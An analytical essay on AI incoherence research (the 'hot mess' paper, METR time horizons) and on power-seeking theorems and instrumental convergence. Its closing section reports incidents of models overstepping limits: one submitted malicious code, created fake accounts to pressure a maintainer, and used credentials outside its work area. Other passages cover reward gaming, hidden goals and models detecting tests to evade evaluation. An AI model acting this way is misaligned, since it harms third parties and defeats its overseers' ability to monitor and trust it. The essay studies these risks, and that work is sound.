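If losses push agents towards consistency, more capable agents should usually be more coherent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence and tested it with a small survey.

One volunteer listed AI models, another listed non-human organisms, a third listed well-known people, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters didn't know the hypothesis.

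Hägele, Gema and colleagues reproduce the instructions in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?", which they were to treat as a question about capability, not about how effectively the entity uses it. The second group got one question in three versions, which in slightly shortened form were:

- How well can we explain the entity's behaviour as trying "to optimize a single fixed utility function"?
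- How well does its behaviour fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot, and it had only eleven raters, all of whom knew him. They mostly agreed about which entries were intelligent, though their coherence rankings differed widely.

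One reason may be that the three versions of the coherence question can have different answers. Someone with a demanding job, three children and a large garden isn't optimizing anything simple, but may do all of it well without one part undermining another. Raters may also expect more of intelligent agents. A person who runs the heater with the window open looks incoherent, but a thermostat in the same room doesn't, because it can't close the window.

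The choice of entries could also produce the pattern among organizations. Suppose an organization can become well known by being either very clever or very single-minded. People writing a list won't think of organizations that are neither, so the less clever ones on the list will tend to be single-minded, even if the two traits are unrelated in general. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how intelligent agents behave, though it is decent evidence of how some researchers see them.

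### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the ratings with a measurement. They gave an AI model the same question many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

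error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers scatter around the correct one.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and each of two models gives one of two answers with equal probability.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 11 or 17 | 14 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
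| Larger | 9 or 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The larger model is more accurate on average, and its answers vary less. Its error-incoherence is still more than twice the smaller model's, because its bias fell faster than its variance.

The measure has a simple meaning for computer code, which either passes a test or fails it. If a model's code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). For one test, then,

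error-incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p.

For many equally weighted tests, we divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The result is the probability that the model will pass if it retries one of its failures, chosen at random. High error-incoherence therefore means that retrying often works.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were recent models in mid-2025 but are far from the best today. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, on three kinds of task:

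- *Multiple-choice questions* from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The main results for the Claude and OpenAI models use the probability they gave each option, with a version of the formula adapted to probabilities.
- *Software problems* from SWE-bench, where a model works as an agent, editing real code over many steps.
- *Safety questions*, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals or being disconnected.

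Error-incoherence rose on all three with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. In one extreme case, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched in almost every sample between two answers to a question about being disconnected. Removing the answer options from the safety questions left no clear target from which to measure bias, but the content of the answers still generally varied more when the reasoning was longer.

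Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model may reason for longer because it is undecided between two answers. Some questions may also have several answers that can be defended at length but only one that can be defended briefly, in which case longer attempts would vary more regardless of the model.

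The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, but the rise was noisy. Results for two other families, Gemma3 and Llama3, were broadly similar, except that Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent" and the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

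Combining answers reduced error-incoherence. The average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but 1/E of the variance. For the larger model in the table, averaging 4 answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and the error-incoherence from 80% to 50%, and averaging 32 would cut it to 11%. The researchers confirmed this pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 answers to each question. However, an agent can't use averaging to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a file. Settings that let models reason for longer also lowered error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models used the extra time to correct mistakes.

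In a final experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer. They used a standard algorithm to minimize a bowl-shaped function of four variables from 20,000 random starting points. They trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each of the algorithm's steps from the current position, then let the networks take 2,048 steps on their own. Larger networks ended up closer to the minimum. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, so the larger networks had higher error-incoherence. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

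That experiment measures something slightly different from the others. The networks always chose their most probable output, so repeated attempts from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points.

### Whether inconsistent errors are reassuring

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the experiments don't support this forecast.

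One of his objections is that error-incoherence doesn't measure how large the error is. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, almost all of its error is variance, but there is hardly any error. Such a model could be extremely effective at its task. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0.

RobertM also points out that a consistent error need not come from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. A child who always forgets to carry the one will get the same sums wrong every time, but so would a child who wanted to fail, and the measure would score the two alike. So a fall in bias as models grow may only reflect greater ability, and is poor evidence that they are acquiring better goals.

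The tasks also leave out one likely source of wrong goals, which is training that fails to reward what developers want. Hägele and colleagues count this as one part of bias, and a model's failure to do what its training rewards as the other. They believe the first part was negligible in their experiments, where the correct answers were clear. Where it isn't negligible, they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would more reliably do the wrong thing it was rewarded for.

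The promise-keeping test on OpenAI's o3 may be an example. If we treat keeping the promise as passing a test and the runs as repeats of one scenario, error-incoherence equals the share of runs in which the model kept its promise. Among versions that believed the grader rewarded breaking the promise, further training lowered that share from 60% to 13%, making the failure both more common and more consistent.

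Variation isn't always a mistake, either. A commenter on RobertM's post observed that the best strategy is partly random in many games, such as poker, where a player who bluffs predictably will lose. A model that is good at creative writing should also produce different stories when someone asks for a story twice.

Another commenter considered the result for longer tasks trivial, arguing that harder tasks lead to more mistakes, so the share of error that comes from mistakes has to rise unless models also become more malicious. But many mistakes are consistent, and the measure counts those as bias. If a model had the same chance of passing every test in a task, its error-incoherence would equal that chance, so it would be lower on harder tasks. The finding could therefore have come out the other way, so it is evidence about how models fail, even if not about their goals.

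David Johnston offered a partial defence in the comments. He argued that if AI systems learn to be very good at achieving things before they learn the right thing to achieve, their failures should be consistent, because a system that knows the best way to reach its goal has little reason to act at random. If capable systems mostly fail inconsistently, this worrying scenario is somewhat less likely. Johnston thought the paper provided only "extremely weak evidence" against the scenario. RobertM replied that a system hiding its real goal would look friendly while researchers measured it, whatever the mixture of its remaining errors. This weakens the evidence further, because a deceptive system would give correct answers on purpose and its test errors would mostly be unintentional.

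In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism. The author wrote that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study hadn't covered other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, such as how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" but still predicts that advanced systems will tend to fail in ways that serve no stable goal.

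Hägele and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons to expect this. The first is that systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small fraction of all the systems that could move through a space as large as a language model's. RobertM replies, quoting the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English also make up a vanishingly small fraction. Training doesn't choose systems at random, so we can't use the fraction to predict what it will produce.

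The second reason is better. Small random errors add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. If AI systems couldn't correct their errors, those errors would limit the length of the tasks they can complete, and we can check whether there is such a limit.

### The length of tasks that models can finish

The research group METR measures this with what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task, then fits a curve to each AI system's successes and failures. In the simplest form of that curve, a system with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t with probability

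P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where k measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the system completes half the time. The hours are hours of human work, not the time the AI takes.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of which involved software.

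We can estimate what this implies about reliability. Suppose a task consists of one step for each minute of human work, and one uncorrected error at any step ruins it. With a chance e of such an error at each step, a system completes n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To succeed half the time, it needs

- for 60 steps (1 hour), e ≈ 0.0115, or one uncorrected error in about 87 steps;
- for 1,620 steps (27 hours), e ≈ 0.00043, or one in about 2,300.

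Real tasks aren't this uniform, and a system can improve by noticing and repairing its errors instead of making fewer. Either way, far fewer errors now cause a task to fail. Accumulating variance hasn't stopped models from completing much longer tasks, and if there is a limit, it has risen a lot in 20 months.

The exact figures are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The same error would move earlier horizons in the same direction,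 so most of the growth would remain.

However, the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The similar difficulty of the shorter tasks can't explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, which began above that range.

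A more serious limitation is that long horizons on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so models may have learned to pursue a goal consistently mainly in tasks where they get clear feedback on their mistakes.

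### Consistency, persistence and lasting goals

These findings seem to conflict only if coherence is one thing. An agent could be coherent in at least three ways (leaving aside axiomatic coherence, which concerns its preferences):

- *Consistency between attempts.* It does much the same thing each time it faces the same task.
- *Persistence within a task.* It keeps its actions directed at the task's goal until it finishes.
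- *Service of one lasting goal.* It works towards the same outcome across many tasks, including when nobody has asked it to.

A freelance programmer may finish every project, but write a different program each time a client asks for the same thing and stop caring about each project once the client has paid. This programmer is persistent without being consistent between attempts or pursuing a lasting goal through the work.

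Hägele and colleagues measured consistency between attempts, and only for errors. Their results support the claim that when 2025 models failed on long tasks, another attempt would often have gone differently. METR's horizons are evidence of persistence, because a system that forgot what it was doing could rarely complete a day's work. The two measurements don't contradict each other. A model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks has the same horizon whether it completes the same half of them on every attempt (an error-incoherence of 0) or has an even chance on each task (an error-incoherence of 50%).

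Persistence probably matters more than consistency for how much a system can achieve. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that uses 90% of them coherently has 9 effective units, while one with 100 units that uses 40% has 40. Agents could therefore become less coherent and more dangerous as they become more intelligent.

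Failures of persistence can have several causes, and a single score doesn't separate them. An agent may forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or remember everything and still make the wrong choice. Researchers could tell these apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to gather more information first. If neither changes the agent's behavior, the cause is more likely to be its priorities than its memory.

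Neither study tests for a lasting goal, because the researchers supplied the goal of every task and each attempt started from scratch. The survey came closest to asking about lasting goals, but it recorded only opinions. Better evidence comes from experiments on elicited preferences, in which models worked barely harder for outcomes they ranked highly, and from the o3 tests, in which one model sided with its grader across many coding tasks.

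Researchers could test for a lasting goal directly by giving a persistent agent a long series of unrelated jobs, each with a small, optional opportunity to advance some outcome that its instructions don't mention, such as more funding for a particular cause. An agent without a lasting goal would ignore these opportunities or take them haphazardly. If the agent kept advancing the same outcome from one job to the next, even though this made its work worse, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting goal than a long time horizon or low error-incoherence. The agent would have to be unaware of the test, though, because one that wanted to hide its goal could pass up the opportunities.

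## Power-seeking theorems and the agents they describe

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as resources or survival, would be useful to agents for many different final goals. A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that proves theorems both fail if someone switches them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of the claim in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published its best-known statement in 2012. If they are right, we can predict some of what an advanced AI system will do without knowing its final goals.

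For years, the case that rational agents would seek power rested on informal examples like the robots. Then *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim for one kind of idealized agent. Few people dispute the proof, but there is disagreement about whether any real agent is similar enough to the idealized one for the theorem to apply.

### Why most goals favor more options

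Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the agent stays for good. The right door leads to a landing, from which the agent can enter room B or room C and stay there for good. Each place yields a fixed reward per step, drawn independently from the same distribution, so we have no reason to expect any room to be better than another. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

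If γ is close to 1, the agent discounts future reward very little, so almost all that matters is which room it ends up in. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best, and two are behind the right door, so the optimal policy (the best rule for what to do in each situation) goes right with probability 2/3. If γ is close to 0, the agent compares only room A with the landing, and the optimal policy goes right with probability 1/2.

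We can also work out what happens in between if the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Going left is worth A per step. Going right is worth (1 − γ) times the landing's reward plus γ times the better of B and C. The landing's reward averages 1/2 and the better of two rooms averages 2/3. Since A is uniform, the chance that it falls below some value between 0 and 1 is that value, so

P(right) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

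At γ = 0.9, the agent goes right with probability 65%. With n rooms behind the right door and γ close to 1, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 rooms.

The hallway has the same structure as an example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alex Turner's blog post about the theorem, where an agent can eat candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If room A is shutdown, the agent does better under most reward functions by staying switched on. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. Once a ghost catches the player, only the "game over" screen remains, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. The player therefore does better under most reward functions by avoiding the ghosts, even though few of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

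Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from then on, averaged over possible reward functions. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution and there is little discounting, room A has a power of 1/2, the landing 2/3 and the hallway 3/4.

Their general result doesn't require independent rewards. It applies to any reward function and considers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements, and the right door is better in four of them. Whenever A is the best room, swapping its reward with B's makes the right door better, so the right door is better in at least as many arrangements as the left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that more swaps of this kind produce larger majorities. In one environment from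 the original paper, it raises the minimum share of arrangements that favor avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters.

But more power doesn't always make an action optimal. Suppose one road leads to a town where the agent can stay or continue to a crossroads, and a second road leads straight to the crossroads, where the agent can choose between two other towns. The agent can reach all three towns by the first road, which has a power of 3/4, but only two by the second, which has a power of 2/3. Yet with little discounting, the first road is optimal only when the town along it is the best of the three, which is a third of the time, because the second road is a faster way to the other two. Turner and colleagues prove the general point using an environment with the same numbers.

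### What the theorem assumes

The argument for avoiding shutdown relies on four assumptions:

- *Optimality.* The agent always follows the best policy for its reward function.
- *A symmetric spread of rewards.* Every way of shuffling the rewards among the states counts equally.
- *A known environment.* There are finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it knows the probabilities of what each action will lead to.
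- *Shutdown as a dead end.* Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide information from the agent, and that developers try to choose good rewards. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

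Optimality matters less than one might expect. Suppose the agent heads for the best room only 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. It still goes right with probability

0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 2/3.

Errors that don't favor any particular room make no difference, but errors matter if some options are hard to find. Turner and colleagues describe a branch with three final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An agent that learns by trial and error would do better in a branch with two final states that are easy to find.

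The symmetric spread of rewards matters much more. Suppose developers train the agent to shut down when asked, and the training makes room A the best room 90% of the time. The agent then goes right only 10% of the time, and adding a thousand rooms behind the right door wouldn't change that unless it also made the training less reliable. The theorem doesn't model training, so we can't use it to determine whether training is this reliable.

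In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) illustrates the last assumption with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. In the hallway, we could replace room A with three such rooms. Three of the five rooms would then be behind the left door, so most reward functions would favour going left. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland.

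The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting rooms are all alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic, but points out that this gives up the counting argument, since the number of states no longer matters. I think the defender's best fallback is that most goals people worry about concern the outside world, which an agent can't affect from Dreamland or after shutdown. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

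### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad also separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- *Goal realization.* Certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

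Thorstad uses human restraint as evidence that agents don't always pursue what would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want a salary, far fewer would commit robbery for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives a simpler reason why a useful thing may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

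These examples refute the inference that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them, but they don't contradict the theorem. The theorem's reward functions already cover everything the agent cares about, including any dislike of robbery. Thorstad's values correspond to a reward function that favors restraint, and such functions may be a minority of all possible ones. The examples show that the process that produces people doesn't draw their values evenly from all the possibilities.

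Whether AI systems would show similar restraint depends on whether they share its causes. An AI system that didn't care about other people or the law would lack those reasons to hold back. Human restraint is also weaker evidence about the catastrophic claim than about robbery, because very few people have ever had a realistic chance of gaining complete power.

Thorstad expects training to instil some of the relevant values. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of ways to arrange the values that favor harm, but it wouldn't make him more likely to harm her. Similarly, an AI system that learned from reasonably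 good data might reliably come to prefer shutdown to harming people, however many harmful options it had.

As evidence that language models understand such things, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up its search for a cure. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood the problem with the plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do during a task.

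### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about her choices.

In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them involves gathering resources. Gallow allows her to care about the act itself as well as its results, so if she loves calculating digits of π, she may not want to stop to acquire a bigger computer. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, but the probability that she chooses any given act is still at least 25% with three acts and at least 12.5% with four.

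Two more biases appear when Sia will face further choices, one of them towards keeping her current desires. Suppose that if she keeps her desires, she can later choose between two prizes, but if she changes them, she will certainly take the first. She is then comparing one possible future with the better of two others, as in the hallway. If we draw her liking for each future independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

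The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, which isn't the same as a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, because she can take the safe option in any one of the rounds or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with Russian roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she risks her life in the first round 91% of the time.

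Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. An expected utility maximizer with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers all the same lotteries and some more. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can usually produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

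Most real options involve trade-offs, however, and it may then be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two abilities:

| Ability | Chance of a good outcome if nine of the ten are good | Chance of a good outcome if only one is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely | 100% | 11% |
| Make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others | 92% | 25% |

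An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please would rather boost the one good outcome. We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power avoids this problem.

He therefore concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may not help much with prediction, except when absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so no trade-off would remain. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. The forecast is thus least informative about an AI system that lives among many rivals of similar strength and most informative about one that could realistically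 take over, but nobody can observe such a system before it exists.

One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order. Agents conflict when they want different things and won't give way, which depends on their goals.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

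Turner and Richard Ngo argued online about whether the theorem helps us understand real agents. Ngo thought optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. He argued that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and need infinite computation. By the same standard, an optimal human would be born knowing vast amounts of information, and we learn nothing about how people behave from imagining such a human. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but he could safely predict that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wouldn't take over the world.

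Turner replied that simplified models are a normal first step. Once we understand why optimal agents avoid shutdown, we can ask whether the same reasons apply to less capable ones. If we can see that staying switched on makes most goals easier to achieve, a more intelligent agent should see it too.

Ngo answered that a simplified model can be misleading, not just inexact, because it may describe a different thing altogether. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill at a task only in very simple cases. Separately, he argued that the goals agents learn may be distributed very differently from the reward functions developers could write down. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan to bring about outcomes. In that case, most reward functions could favor seeking power even if most trained agents didn't seek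 it.

Turner later decided that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring him had been a serious error. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* saying that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to the post's picture of reward for the same reason he gave when arguing that trained agents need not aim at reward. But Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to a utility function that an agent uses internally to plan.

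Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar used a similar approach in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They start with the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. These goals match in the situations that training covered but can differ in new ones, as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" did in CoinRun. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of these goals, effectively at random. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it that choice.

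This is an improvement because training now rules out many goals and the agent no longer has to be optimal for the developers' reward function. But the agent's goal is still assumed to be drawn at random from those that remain. Whatever makes training favor some of these goals over others could strengthen the result or reverse it. For example, a model that learned from human text to respect other people's property might also do so in new situations, even though a goal that ignored property would have earned the same rewards in training.

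### What models have done

AI systems have recently done some of what instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute describes the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and reports that no harm resulted.

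Anthropic has also run tests with deliberately weakened barriers to measure how often its models use credentials or files from outside their assigned work area. According to Help Net Security's report on the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These cases show that trained models sometimes use forbidden means that help with a task, which is goal pursuit in Thorstad's sense, though far from the catastrophic kind. They provide much less support for the theorems, which concern what most goals would favor. The models were working on tasks people had given them, and a model rewarded in training for finishing tasks by any available means would behave the same way even if most other goals gave no reason to seek power. The theorems would have stronger support if models with very different tasks all collected access they didn't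 need at the time and tried to keep it afterwards.

The drop from 39% to 3.1% is evidence against the idea that capable agents will cross such lines whatever their training. Both models could presumably recognize that the files were useful, so something other than usefulness must explain most of the difference. If the cause is better training, the drop supports Thorstad's view that developers can make some values much more likely than others.

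The July incident fits Thorstad's view less well. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Those answers didn't predict what Mythos 5 did, and GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone cancer is the same kind of evidence.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned testing more often. Mythos 5.2 voices this suspicion more than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

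To see how much this could matter, suppose a model suspects a test 96% of the time and never crosses a line when it does. If it crosses a line in 3.1% of all cases, it must do so in

0.031 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 78%

of the cases where it suspects nothing. This is an extreme possibility and not an estimate. The two figures come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or change its behaviour because of it. At the other extreme, suspicion makes no difference and the rate is 3.1% in both kinds of case. Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion would narrow the range, but only partly, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.
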